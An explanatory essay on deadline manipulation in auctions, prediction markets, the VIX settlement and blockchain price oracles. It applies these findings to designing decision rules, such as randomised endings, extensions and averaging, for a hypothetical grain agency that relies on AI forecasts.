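In all three treatments, about 40% of bidders bid late at first. As they gained experience, their behavior moved in opposite directions depending on how the auction ended, as it had on the internet, so the ending rule alone can produce the pattern. The last column shows that a hard close also makes the price less informative before the end. Someone watching the reliable hard close after the early stage would have seen a price less than half the final one.

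Late bidding was more common in the hard close where bids couldn't get lost than in the one where they could. Under the model with Ana and Ben, it should have been less common, because waiting is profitable only if bids sometimes get lost. The result fits the other explanation for sniping, in which experienced bidders wait so that people who raise their bids step by step can't respond.

Revenue and efficiency (how often the bidder with the higher value won) were highest under the soft close and lowest in the sealed-bid auction, but the differences were small and only just passed a lenient statistical test. Over all rounds, the two hard closes performed about equally well. But in rounds 10 to 18, the bidder with the higher value won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived and 88% when some got lost. Median revenue was $6.73 and $6.62, respectively. Ariely and colleagues warn against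 applying these figures to real auctions, which often have more than two bidders and fewer lost bids. The effect on timing is much better established, because it appears in both the laboratory and the field.

### Innocent reasons for being late

A sniper who bids what an item is worth to her isn't misreporting its value, and many people bid late for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Roth and Ockenfels list several: people procrastinate, search pages show the auctions ending soonest first, buyers may want to keep their options open while the same item is for sale elsewhere, and some grow more attached to an item as the auction goes on. These reasons probably explain some of the late bidding on Amazon, where 23% of auctions received their last bid in the final hour.

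Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction. Only 20% replied. Of these, 91% said they usually planned to bid late, and most of them wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. But fewer than 10%, mostly beginners, seemed not to understand proxy bidding and thought they had to be present at the end. Both groups bid late, so one couldn't tell them apart by the timing of their bids.

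It is even less useful as evidence against a forecaster, because an honest forecast on day 30 should differ from the one on day 29 if there has been news in between. The grain agency should look at the direction of late changes as well as their timing. Honest forecasts shouldn't drift predictably up or down, because a forecaster who expects to raise her forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The agency has good reason to suspect manipulation if the AI system's forecasts tend to rise on day 30, but only in months when they were already close to 60%, and shortages then occur less often than predicted. It would need many months of data to be confident.

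### Random endings

A bidder can't wait until the last second if she doesn't know when the auction will end. In a *candle auction*, the auctioneer lit a candle and sold the item to whoever had the highest bid when the flame went out. According to Parity, which develops the Polkadot blockchain, the earliest accounts come from fourteenth-century France, and English merchants sold furs this way until the eighteenth century.

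Polkadot revived random endings for its auctions, which lease places on its network to other blockchains. *Overview of Polkadot and its Design Considerations* (2020) describes a bidding window of several hours, after which the system decides retroactively when the auction ended. The designers wanted to prevent sniping and considered sealed bids difficult to implement. On a blockchain, unlike on eBay, some participants can see a rival's bid before it takes effect. Häfner and Stewart (2021), in *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions*, study how a random close affects bidding when some people have this advantage.

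*Structural Advantages for Integrated Builders in MEV-Boost* (2023) uses a candle auction to model the contest between fast and slow bidders for the right to assemble a block of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The slow bidder has to commit first, and the fast bidder may then get a chance to see the block's latest value and respond. He outbids her if the value has risen above her offer, and lets her win and overpay if it has fallen below. She has to allow for this risk when she makes her offer, but the risk is smaller when the fast bidder is less likely to get a last chance to respond.

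There is less experimental evidence on candle auctions than on soft closes. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* tested them with items that were worth the same to every bidder, though bidders didn't know exactly how much. The seller did better under the candle auction than under a hard close, both in theory and in the experiment.

Some stock exchanges, including those in London and Hong Kong, have randomised the end of their closing auctions within a short window. This makes it hard to place a large order too late for other traders to respond. Such orders can be especially profitable when the closing price also determines what other contracts pay.

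The grain agency could do something similar by waiting until day 30 is over, drawing one of days 21 to 30 at random and acting on that day's forecast. The honest forecast is still 55%, and raising one day's forecast to 60% still costs 5*c*. But this now gives the miller only a 10% chance of a release, so it is worth doing only if the stake is more than 50*c*, compared with 5*c* when the agency always uses day 30. Raising all ten forecasts guarantees a release but costs 50*c*, so it too is worth doing only if the stake is more than 50*c*.

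This tenfold increase assumes the miller has to pay again each day. If a single planted news report can keep the forecast at 60% from day 21 to day 30, the random draw adds little protection. The draw must also be impossible to predict or influence and must come after the window closes. It must happen only once, because an official who could draw again after an unwelcome result would control the decision.

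**A random ending also throws away late information.** A bidder who knows what an item is worth to her loses nothing by bidding before the window opens, because her bid stands until someone beats it, but a forecaster can't account for news that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a neighbouring country bans grain exports on day 29, and the honest forecast jumps from 55% to 80%. There is an 80% chance that the draw will select an earlier day, in which case the agency will keep its grain in the warehouse despite the ban. On average, the forecast it uses will be four and a half days old.

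This matters more when the facts change quickly. *TimeBoost* (2025) examines auctions in which traders buy faster access to a blockchain for one minute before they know how profitable that minute will be. Their bids predicted average profits over longer periods reasonably well but were very noisy predictors of profits in the next minute. Similarly, a seasonal rainfall forecast may be almost as useful a week later, but a flood forecast can be useless after a day. An agency that needs the latest information should keep the random window short, although this also gives a manipulator fewer days to cover.

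### Bidders made of software

Late bidding has so far persisted when machines do the bidding, which suggests that human slowness isn't its only cause. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) simulated automated bidders in blockchain auctions lasting about 12 seconds. Adaptive bidders could respond to a rival that revealed its bid more than 50 milliseconds before the end, but not to one that waited longer. The last-minute bidders kept their advantage across a range of network delays. But when the ending was uncertain, they sometimes waited too long and missed it.

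Waiting also lets a fast bidder use newer information. *Timing Advantages in Onchain Auctions* (2025), from the investment firm Paradigm, compares this to owning a financial option. A trader who can decide after everyone else will buy if the price has moved in his favour and otherwise do nothing. The advantage depends on how volatile the price is and how much later he can act, so even a few milliseconds may be valuable in a volatile market.

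There is little evidence on language models. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid against one another in simulated eBay auctions with ten bidding periods. When auctions ended at a fixed time, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, this happened in 2 of 30, and the median decisive bid moved from the last period to between the fifth and sixth.

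The models clearly responded to the rule, but the reason is uncertain. The instructions said the auction was on eBay, and GPT-4o's training data probably included plenty of advice about sniping there. The models may have imitated human bidders without working out that waiting was profitable. An experiment with an unfamiliar auction name and invented rules would help to distinguish imitation from reasoning. Shah and colleagues were also testing whether language models could stand in for human bidders, not how AI agents would behave with their own interests at stake.

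They tested closing rules only with GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. In their sealed-bid auctions, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. If stronger models did the same on eBay, they would have less reason to snipe against one another, because none would raise its bids step by step. They could still profit by sniping against people or weaker models.

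### From bids to forecasts

Some reasons for late bidding depended on human delay and unreliable connections. AI systems rarely forget a deadline, and nearly all their forecasts arrive. If one submission in a thousand failed, Ana and Ben would each expect only about two cents from waiting. The ten minutes Amazon allowed would also be far more than an AI system needs to submit a new forecast.

The advantage of leaving no time for a response does carry over from auctions. The grain agency's analysts may need two days to telephone warehouses and discover that a report of spoiled grain is false. If the miller plants the report on day 30 instead of day 28, they won't have time to correct it before the decision, however fast the AI system is. The agency should therefore base the length of any extension on the time its slowest important check takes.

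For example, the agency could extend its deadline whenever the forecast crosses 60% in the last two days, and decide only after two days without another crossing. The miller would then have to keep the forecast at 60% on days 30, 31 and 32, at a cost of 15*c* instead of 5*c*, while the analysts looked for the false report. A real shortage would still lead to a release, but two days later. That delay may be acceptable for grain but could be too long for flood aid.

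Forecasts also lack the rising price that makes soft closes work in auctions. Each eBay or Amazon bid had to be higher than the last, and the winner had to pay, so bidding eventually became too expensive to continue. A forecast can move up and down indefinitely. The merchant who wants to prevent a release could push it to 59% on day 31, let it return to 60% on day 32 and push it down again on day 33, extending the deadline with each crossing. An institution that uses a soft close for forecasts therefore needs to limit the number of extensions. If everyone knows the limit, a manipulator can wait for the hard close at the end of the last extension. The agency could make the length of that extension random, but it should never be shorter than the two days the analysts need.

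Rules can also restrict late activity directly. When the US government auctioned radio spectrum, its "activity rules" stopped bidders from waiting until the end to enter. A similar rule could require every AI system that contributes to a decision to submit forecasts from the first day, so that the agency can compare its final forecast with earlier ones. This would have few drawbacks. Limiting how far a forecast can move in the final days would be riskier. A limit of five points a day would still allow the miller's change from 55% to 60%, but it would delay the honest jump to 80% after the export ban.

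## Settling on the price at a single moment

Distorting a market price at a deadline can be much cheaper than bidding late on eBay, where the bidder had to pay if she won. A trader can buy an asset to raise its price, collect on a separate contract that depends on that price, and sell the asset minutes later.

A futures contract fixes the price of something that two people will exchange later. Under *physical delivery*, the seller of silver futures hands over silver. Under *cash settlement*, one side just pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the *settlement price*, which is the market price at a stated time. Cash settlement prevents an old form of manipulation, in which a trader buys up the available silver and overcharges the sellers who have to deliver it, but Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed that it still allows another form.

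Suppose a trader holds futures on 10,000 ounces of silver. Just before settlement, she buys 1,000 ounces in the *spot market*, where people trade silver itself, and raises the price by 20 cents. Her futures gain $2,000. When the price falls back, she loses at most $200 on the silver. She doesn't need to know what silver is worth. Kumar and Seppi found that profits from this strategy fall to zero as more manipulators compete, but that their trading still affects liquidity, meaning how cheaply others can trade.

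A *binary contract*, which pays a fixed sum if a stated condition holds and nothing otherwise, makes the strategy more attractive. Suppose the trader instead holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if silver settles at $30 or more. If silver is at $29.90, the same $200 push earns her $10,000. If it is at $29, the push earns her nothing, but like the miller, she can wait for an occasion when the price is closer to $30.

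### Polymarket's five-minute contract

On 12 February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket began offering contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. Each contract pays $1 if the price at the end is at least as high as at the start, and a new one begins every five minutes, day and night. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied the first eight weeks of these contracts.

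The prices came from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Several firms each calculate an average across the exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Chainlink's operators each take the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' answers. A manipulator doesn't necessarily have to trade on many exchanges at once to move this number, because traders profit from price gaps between exchanges and quickly close them. A jump on Binance, the largest exchange, can therefore move the combined price. In about 85% of the periods that Dai and colleagues checked, Binance's price ended on the same side of the starting price as Polymarket's official result. The exceptions were periods in which Bitcoin hardly moved.

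In the median period, Bitcoin ended only 6.6 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent) from where it started, or $66 on a bitcoin worth $100,000. Traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A manipulator only had to move the price by a few basis points in the last seconds, not outweigh all that trading.

### The last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues compared the eight weeks after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered contracts of this type. On Binance, they measured *net order flow*, the gap between purchases and sales by traders who accept prices already on offer. Net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to earlier in the same five minutes, was about 50% higher after the launch than before it, and price moves were 15% larger by the same measure. About a tenth of the final move then reversed within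 ten seconds, which did not happen before the launch.

Something else in the Bitcoin market might have changed between 2025 and February 2026, so the study also compared periods after the launch with one another. In about 6% of them, the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the result. In these near-even periods, the final order flow relative to earlier trading was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the final price move reversed. There is no obvious reason why an unrelated change in Bitcoin trading would follow the odds on Polymarket.

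The reversal matters because real news should change the price permanently. But most of the final move didn't reverse, so this test can't show how much of the late trading was manipulation.

### Picking out the suspicious periods

Dai and colleagues looked for the periods most likely to contain a deliberate push. They scored each period by dividing the size of the net order flow in its last ten seconds by the median for the ten-second intervals in its first 250 seconds. The median period scored about 0.9. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which was 1,613 of the 16,073 periods, all scoring at least 16.11. The score uses only trades on Binance, not the contract's price or result, so a period couldn't enter the group just because an underdog had won.

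This method can't establish that the periods it labels "manipulated" really were. Any set of data has a top tenth, so 1,613 isn't an estimate of how often manipulation happened. The score also tends to be higher for quiet periods, because it divides by earlier trading. This probably explains part of the finding that 44% of the labelled periods fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the rest, although a manipulator would also prefer quiet hours, when moving the price takes less money. The score doesn't use the odds, so it is harder to dismiss the finding that 18.7% of the labelled periods were near even, compared with 4.4% of the rest.

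The late trading often changed who won. The table shows how often the underdog won, grouped by the favourite's price ten seconds before the end.

| Favourite's chance, according to Polymarket | Underdog wins in normal periods | Underdog wins after a push against the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
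| 90% or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

In the 304 pushes in the last row, an underdog that cost less than ten cents paid $1 about a third of the time. But we can't tell from these figures why anyone traded, since a person who buys a lot of Bitcoin for an innocent reason also raises the price and helps the "up" side win.

### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under the address of the trader's account, or *wallet*. Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the 1,613 labelled periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Another 227 behaved like *market makers*, who earn money by continually offering to buy and sell. The researchers counted the rest as retail traders.

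| Group | Wallets | Profit in labelled periods | Profit in normal periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These profits don't include Polymarket's fees or the cost of trading on Binance, which could be large. The manipulators made an average of $5,096 per labelled period, while the net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million. If they placed all those orders themselves, a 0.3% loss on buying and reselling the Bitcoin would cancel their profit.

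**Choosing wallets by their profits also guarantees that the chosen group made money.** Among 243,155 wallets, some would have done very well in the labelled periods by luck. Lucky wallets would also roughly break even in other periods, as these 821 did, so the comparison with normal periods is evidence against general trading skill but doesn't rule out luck. The retail losses have the same weakness, because one trader's gain on Polymarket is another's loss, and removing the winners leaves a group that lost money.

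Dai and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the two cutoffs, and the manipulators' gain ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million. But every combination still selects winners. Applying the same rule to 1,613 randomly chosen normal periods would show how large a gain luck alone can produce. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which provided a different kind of test.

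The evidence on intent is indirect too. The Binance data don't identify traders, so only the timing connects the 821 wallets to the late orders for Bitcoin.

### Could it have been hedging?

The main innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging. If they have sold many "up" contracts, they lose money when Bitcoin rises. They can offset this by buying Bitcoin, and their purchases might unintentionally push its price above the starting level.

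Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The first is that market makers had almost nothing to hedge in many of the periods whose outcome late trading overturned. When one side has a 95% chance of winning with ten seconds left, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so a market maker gains little by hedging it with Bitcoin. Yet favourites priced at 90% or more lost about a third of the time when a push ran against them.

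Their second reason is the timing. In periods that ended with an upward push, the market makers' net sales of "up" contracts grew steadily to about 1,350. If they had been hedging as they went, they would have bought Bitcoin steadily too. Instead, purchases and sales on Binance almost balanced over the first 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million of net buying came in the last ten seconds.

Market makers could have waited until the end to hedge. Dai and colleagues reply that nobody would buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin to cover a possible loss of about $1,400. This does not rule out hedging, because a binary contract becomes extremely sensitive to the price when the deadline is near and the result is close. Suppose the odds are even with ten seconds left, and Bitcoin typically moves about two basis points in that time. A rise of one basis point then adds about 20 percentage points to the chance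 that "up" wins, which costs the seller of 1,350 contracts about $270. To offset that loss, she would need $2.7 million of Bitcoin.

A program that hedged mechanically could therefore place an order this large, although a sensible trader wouldn't, because the Bitcoin would be at least as risky as the contracts. Mechanical hedging could also amplify a push once the price was back near its starting level, but it doesn't explain what moved the price there in periods that had seemed decided.

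### More liquid but less informative

At the end of near-even periods, the amount of Bitcoin on offer close to the current price on Binance was about 19% higher than the usual pattern would predict, while the equivalent amount on Polymarket was about 64% lower. The increase on Binance is surprising because traders might be expected to withdraw their offers when manipulators are active. Dai and colleagues explain the difference between the two markets with a model.

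An asset is really worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability, and it starts at $100. A contract that costs 50 cents pays $1 if the asset's final price is above $100. Events happen in this order:

1. Someone buys the contract. Everyone sees the purchase, but nobody else knows whether the buyer is a manipulator.
2. An order for the asset arrives. There is a 30% chance that it comes from an informed trader who knows the true value. Otherwise, it comes from someone who buys or sells at random.
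3. A last order for the asset arrives in the same way, unless the contract's buyer is a manipulator, who can then buy the asset herself.
4. The contract settles on the asset's price, plus a random error of up to ten cents either way.

Suppose the first order for the asset is a sale. The market maker lowers the price to $99.70, because the seller may know that the asset is worth only $99. If there are no manipulators, a purchase in step 3 cancels the sale and returns the price to $100, at which the contract has a 50% chance of paying.

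Now suppose there is a 4% chance that the contract's buyer is a manipulator. A manipulator always buys the asset after an early sale, so a late purchase is weaker evidence that somebody knows the asset is worth $101. The market maker therefore raises the price only to about $99.97, and the contract's chance of paying drops to 37%.

The late buyer now pays $99.97 instead of $100, so the market has become more liquid. But the price responds less to a purchase that might have come from an informed trader, so it carries less information about the asset's true value. Some of this loss comes from a simplifying assumption that the manipulator takes the place of an informed trader who might have placed the last order. The rest occurs because the market maker can't tell the manipulator's order from an informed one.

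An ordinary buyer of the contract loses money on average even if she never trades with a manipulator. Her overall chance of being paid falls from 50% to 47%, while the contract still costs 50 cents. In this example, about 70% of what ordinary buyers lose goes to the market maker who sells the contracts, not to the manipulator. The trading records don't clearly confirm this part of the model, because Polymarket's market makers lost money in the labelled periods. In the model, the market maker's gain also disappears if two orders for the asset arrive in step 2 instead of one.

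### Do longer contracts help?

In the model, more trading before the deadline usually moves the price further from where it started, so a single push is less likely to decide the outcome. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, launched in October 2025, allows a test of this because it used the same price source but ended only on the quarter-hour. Dai and colleagues measured how late trading changed at quarter-hours after the launch and subtracted the change at other five-minute marks. The fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the last ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They detected no effect on the size of price moves and found no reversal.

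This is partly because manipulators had fewer opportunities. About 4% of the fifteen-minute periods were near even just before the end, compared with about 6% of the five-minute ones. A day contains 96 fifteen-minute periods and 288 five-minute ones, so manipulators had about four good opportunities a day instead of 17.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model also predicts that manipulators will push the price whenever the result is close, however long the contract. Before February 2026, late order flow in 229 near-even fifteen-minute periods was only about 27% higher than in the others. After the five-minute contract launched, late order flow at quarter-hours when only the fifteen-minute contract was near even was about three times as high as when neither contract was, and more of the price move reversed. There were only 132 of these cases, but they suggest that the fifteen-minute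 contract could be manipulated too. Perhaps few traders had learned the method in 2025.

A longer contract therefore gives manipulators fewer chances, but it may not protect the close results that remain. When the two contracts end together, a manipulator may also be able to win both by moving the price once. In the 11 cases where they ended together and both were near even, late order flow was about 48 times as high as when a five-minute contract ended alone with its result already clear.

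### The dispute over the VIX

A similar argument began years earlier over the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to fluctuate. Its value comes from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) explains that an auction of these options determines the official settlement value of VIX contracts. The auction happens monthly, so someone with a large VIX position knows exactly when a small change in option prices will be worth the most.

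In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) found that trading jumped at settlement only in the options that count toward the VIX. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the index. They tested whether hedging could explain the pattern and looked at a similar European contract with a different settlement procedure. They concluded that the evidence fitted manipulation and not the innocent explanations.

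Cboe, the exchange that runs the VIX, rejected this. Its chairman and president responded in an open letter in April 2018, according to CAIA (2018), an association for investment professionals. BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reported that the exchange attributed the jumps to traders who were replacing VIX futures with options. Cboe acknowledged that a single trader's order for 212,000 contracts had contributed to the prices used in that month's settlement. But it considered the order consistent with legitimate trading because the order covered many different options in the proportions of the VIX formula. BloombergQuint's opinion article *Does the VIX need fixing* (2018) objected that such behaviour appeared only at the monthly settlements.

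Later evidence comes from a 2024 thesis by Manuel Leininger at the University of Konstanz, quoted in Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024). Using data on different classes of investors, Leininger found that hedge funds and money managers moved auction prices in the direction that benefited them. From June 2011 to August 2018, deviations in the settlement value caused $4.7 billion of distortions, from which these investors earned $91 million. They also traded options in proportion to each option's influence on the VIX, but this doesn't resolve the dispute, because somebody replacing VIX futures might do the same. Changes in these investors' positions the day before are more suspicious, because they predicted which way the auction would move prices.

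Investors sued Cboe, and a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2020. JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses Chicago Board Options Exchange stock manipulation case* (2020) reports that the investors accused Cboe of a flawed design that let anonymous traders manipulate the settlement, but not of taking part in the manipulation. The dismissal left open whether the traders had manipulated the settlement.

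### AI forecasts with a known reading time

These contracts settled on market prices, so applying the evidence to AI forecasts is an inference. But the incentives are similar when an institution reads a forecast once, at a known time, and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the grain agency's AI system uses the market price of grain at 5 p.m. on day 30 as one of its inputs. If the forecast is about to come out at 59%, the miller could buy enough grain at 4:59 p.m. to raise the price for a minute, then sell it afterward. Distorting the price so briefly may cost little compared with the $100,000 at stake.

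Combining several AI systems may help less than the agency expects. Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but a price change on the largest one could still move the result. Similarly, the median of five AI forecasts offers little protection if all five systems use the same grain price.

The agency should keep collecting forecasts after the decision to see whether late rises reverse. If late rises that push the forecast past 60% tend to disappear on day 31, while those far from 60% persist, someone may be distorting the inputs.

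The agency could also give less weight to any late rise, as the market maker does in the model. But it would then respond less to real warnings too, just as it would if it limited how far forecasts can move in the final days.

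## Averaging over a window: what it prevents and what it leaves open

The miller who buys grain at 4:59 p.m. has to move its price for only one minute. If the AI system used the average price over an eight-hour trading day instead, that minute would make up only 1/480 of the average. The agency could also average the forecasts. Either way, a manipulator has to distort more readings, or a few readings much further. How much harder this is depends on the kind of average.

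### Four ways to average

Suppose a market records prices *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which last for times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Traders exchange volumes *v*₁ to *v*ₙ at those prices. The times add up to *T* and the volumes to *V*. In the table's last column, grain costs $200 a tonne for 29 days, and someone pushes it to $400 on day 30, when a tenth of the month's trading takes place.

| Average | Formula | Weight of the last price | Result |
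|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted mean (TWAP) | (*p*₁*t*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*t*ₙ) / *T* | *t*ₙ / *T* | $206.67 |
| Volume-weighted mean (VWAP) | (*p*₁*v*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ) / *V* | *v*ₙ / *V* | $220.00 |
| Geometric mean (equal times) | (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 1/*n*, applied to its logarithm | $204.67 |
| Median | The middle price after sorting | None, unless it changes which price is in the middle | $200.00 |

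With a time-weighted average price (TWAP), everyone knows the weight of the last price in advance. With a volume-weighted average price (VWAP), a manipulator's own purchases add to the volume, so she can give her distorted price more weight by trading more.

Very high values affect the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean, but very low values affect it more, which makes it a poor choice for forecasts. Suppose the honest forecast is 65% every day, and the merchant who wants no release gets the AI system to report 0.1% on one day out of 30. The arithmetic mean is still 62.8%, but the geometric mean falls to 52.4%, so the agency keeps its grain. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero.

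### What it costs to shift 30 forecasts

Suppose again that the honest forecast is 55%, the cutoff is 60%, and shifting one day's forecast by one point costs *c*. If an agency uses only the last forecast, a manipulator can reach the cutoff for 5*c*. If it averages the last five days, the manipulator needs 25 extra points in total, which cost 25*c*. Averaging all 30 days raises the cost to 150*c*.

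The median of 30 forecasts is the midpoint between the 15th and 16th after sorting. It depends mainly on how many forecasts are above a given level, not on how far above it they are, so one forecast of 100% is harmless. But for the same reason, the manipulator can leave 14 days alone and raise the other 16 to 60%, at a cost of 80*c*.

The median can be much easier to manipulate than this if the honest forecasts form two clusters. Suppose they are 55% on 15 days and 61% on the other 15, so the mean and the median are both 58%. Raising the mean to 60% requires raising the forecasts by a total of 60 points, but the median reaches 60% if just one of the lower forecasts rises from 55% to 59%, which costs only 4*c*.

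So far, the cost has depended on how many points the miller moves the forecasts, but it could instead depend on how many days the miller moves them. For example, the miller might pay someone $1,000 to plant a false report, however far it moves that day's forecast. The table compares the two cases when the honest forecast is always 55%. The trimmed mean leaves out the five highest and five lowest forecasts and averages the rest.

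| Rule | Cost if each point costs *c* | Cost if each falsified day costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast | 5*c* | $1,000 |
| Five-day mean | 25*c* | $1,000 |
| 30-day mean | 150*c* | $4,000 |
| 30-day trimmed mean | 125*c* | $8,000 |
| 30-day median | 80*c* | $15,000 |

When the price per day is fixed, the miller makes each lie as large as possible. A single forecast of 80% shifts the five-day mean enough. Shifting the 30-day mean takes four days of false forecasts, because a forecast can't exceed 100%, so each false one adds at most 45 points to the total. The median takes 15 days instead of 16, because it then falls halfway between 55% and 100%, at 77.5%.

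Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, proved a general version of this pattern. He looked for the average that is most expensive to push to a given level, among those that return the centre of a symmetric set of prices. If the cost depends only on the size of each change, and large changes are disproportionately expensive, the mean is best. The cheapest way to raise the mean is then to raise every price by the same amount, which would raise every other average of this type equally, so none of them can be harder to manipulate. If the cost depends only on the number of prices changed, the median is best. If it depends on both, he found that a trimmed mean is best, at least if the honest prices are all the same, and that it should leave out more values as the fixed cost per price becomes more important.

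He also found that a mean should give more weight to prices that are harder to move. The grain agency could therefore give less weight to forecasts made on weekends, when nobody checks the inputs.

### Polymarket's 60-second average

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts are a real-world test of averaging. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 30 July, Polymarket announced that it would stop settling the contracts on prices at a single moment. On 7 August, it began using 30-second averages for both the starting and final prices, and a week later it lengthened the averaging window to 60 seconds.

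With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The silver trader lost at most $200 by raising the price 20 cents. To raise the average by 20 cents in the last ten seconds, she would have to raise the price itself by $1.20. If that took six times as much silver, she could lose up to $7,200, 36 times as much as before.

Spreading her purchases over the whole minute would cost less. Even if other traders pushed the price back down every ten seconds and she had to start again, six purchases would cost her at most $1,200. With $10,000 at stake, both methods could still be profitable. But she would have to start spending a minute before the end, when she doesn't yet know whether the result will be close enough for her purchases to matter.

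Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch, from 20 May to 6 August, with the 79 days from 14 August to 31 October. They measured net order flow in the last ten seconds relative to earlier trading in the same five minutes. This measure was 30% above its 2025 level before the switch and 13% above it afterward. Before the switch, late order flow was also about 3.3 times as large in periods when the contract was near even as in other periods, but they detected no difference after the switch.

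They also checked whether late pushes still changed who won. By the same definition of a suspicious push, 10.3% of periods had one before the switch and 6.2% had one afterward. The table shows how often the underdog won. The favourite's chance comes from Polymarket's price 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one.

| Favourite's chance | Old rule: normal periods | Old rule: after a push against the favourite | New rule: normal periods | New rule: after a push against the favourite |
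|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90% or more | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Under the new rule, a push against the favourite no longer helped the underdog. The underdog did worse than usual in the closest periods, and it is unclear why.

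The profits nearly disappeared too. Before the switch, the 921 wallets that met the study's definition of a manipulator made $7.4 million in the periods with suspicious pushes. Afterward, only 323 of them still traded these contracts, and they made $8,000 in such periods. The average profit per period fell from $3,168 to about $6. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the switch, because Dai and colleagues chose the wallets for their earlier profits, and any that had just been lucky would have done worse later under either rule. This selection problem doesn't affect the underdogs' results.

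Manipulators could have adapted by trading throughout the final minute. Order flow rose by 3–9% in three of the earlier ten-second intervals, but no more in near-even periods than in others. Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the largest net order flow over the whole minute. Underdogs won unusually often in these periods, 31% of the time instead of 12% when the favourite's chance was 80–90%. But real news would have the same effect. If manipulation were responsible, a few wallets should have made unusual profits in these periods. The 184 wallets that met the profit test for these periods made $1.1 million in them and $3.5 million in normal periods, and they won about equally often in both.

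A before-and-after comparison can't show that the new rule alone stopped the manipulation. Bloomberg's article may have frightened manipulators away, or they may have moved to another exchange. Trading on Polymarket also fell from about $35,600 to $22,600 per period, which made manipulation less rewarding. Comparing near-even periods with others controls for general changes in the Bitcoin market, but not for the effect of bad publicity on manipulators, who care mostly about the near-even periods. Looking separately at the three weeks between the article and the rule change would help. If the pushes continued at full strength during those weeks, publicity is an unlikely explanation.

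Manipulators may also need more than 79 days to learn to exploit an average, just as few traders seem to have manipulated the fifteen-minute contract in its first months.

### One enormous price

Bitcoin's market is large, so holding its price up for a minute is expensive. Many blockchain lending programs take prices from much smaller markets. They use the price of a borrower's collateral to decide how much to lend, so a borrower who inflates that price can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. Hernando-Veciana describes a trader who used $10 million to manipulate prices on the platform Mango Markets and withdrew more than $116 million.

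To prevent this, lenders often use a time-weighted average price (TWAP). Developers assumed that the cost of manipulating a TWAP grows in proportion to the length of its averaging window. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) challenged this assumption for arithmetic means, based on how these markets set prices.

A typical market of this kind is a pool of tokens and dollars, with no market maker. Anyone can trade with the pool, as long as the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. The price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens. If a buyer adds enough dollars to double the amount in the pool, she takes out half the tokens, and the price quadruples. Other traders soon sell tokens to the pool and bring the price back to its true level, at her expense. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in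 AMM-Based Oracles*, give her loss from multiplying the price by *r* as

*y* × (√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2),

where *y* is the number of dollars originally in the pool. Suppose *y* is $1 million and the true price of a token is $1. Raising it to $2 then costs about $121,000.

Suppose a lender averages the prices from 100 consecutive *blocks*, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. The manipulator wants the average to be $2. She could raise the price to $2 in every block, which would cost 100 × $121,000 = $12.1 million. Or, as ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) explains, she could raise it to $101 once and leave it at $1 for the other 99 blocks, which also gives an average of $2. By the formula, this would cost only $8.1 million.

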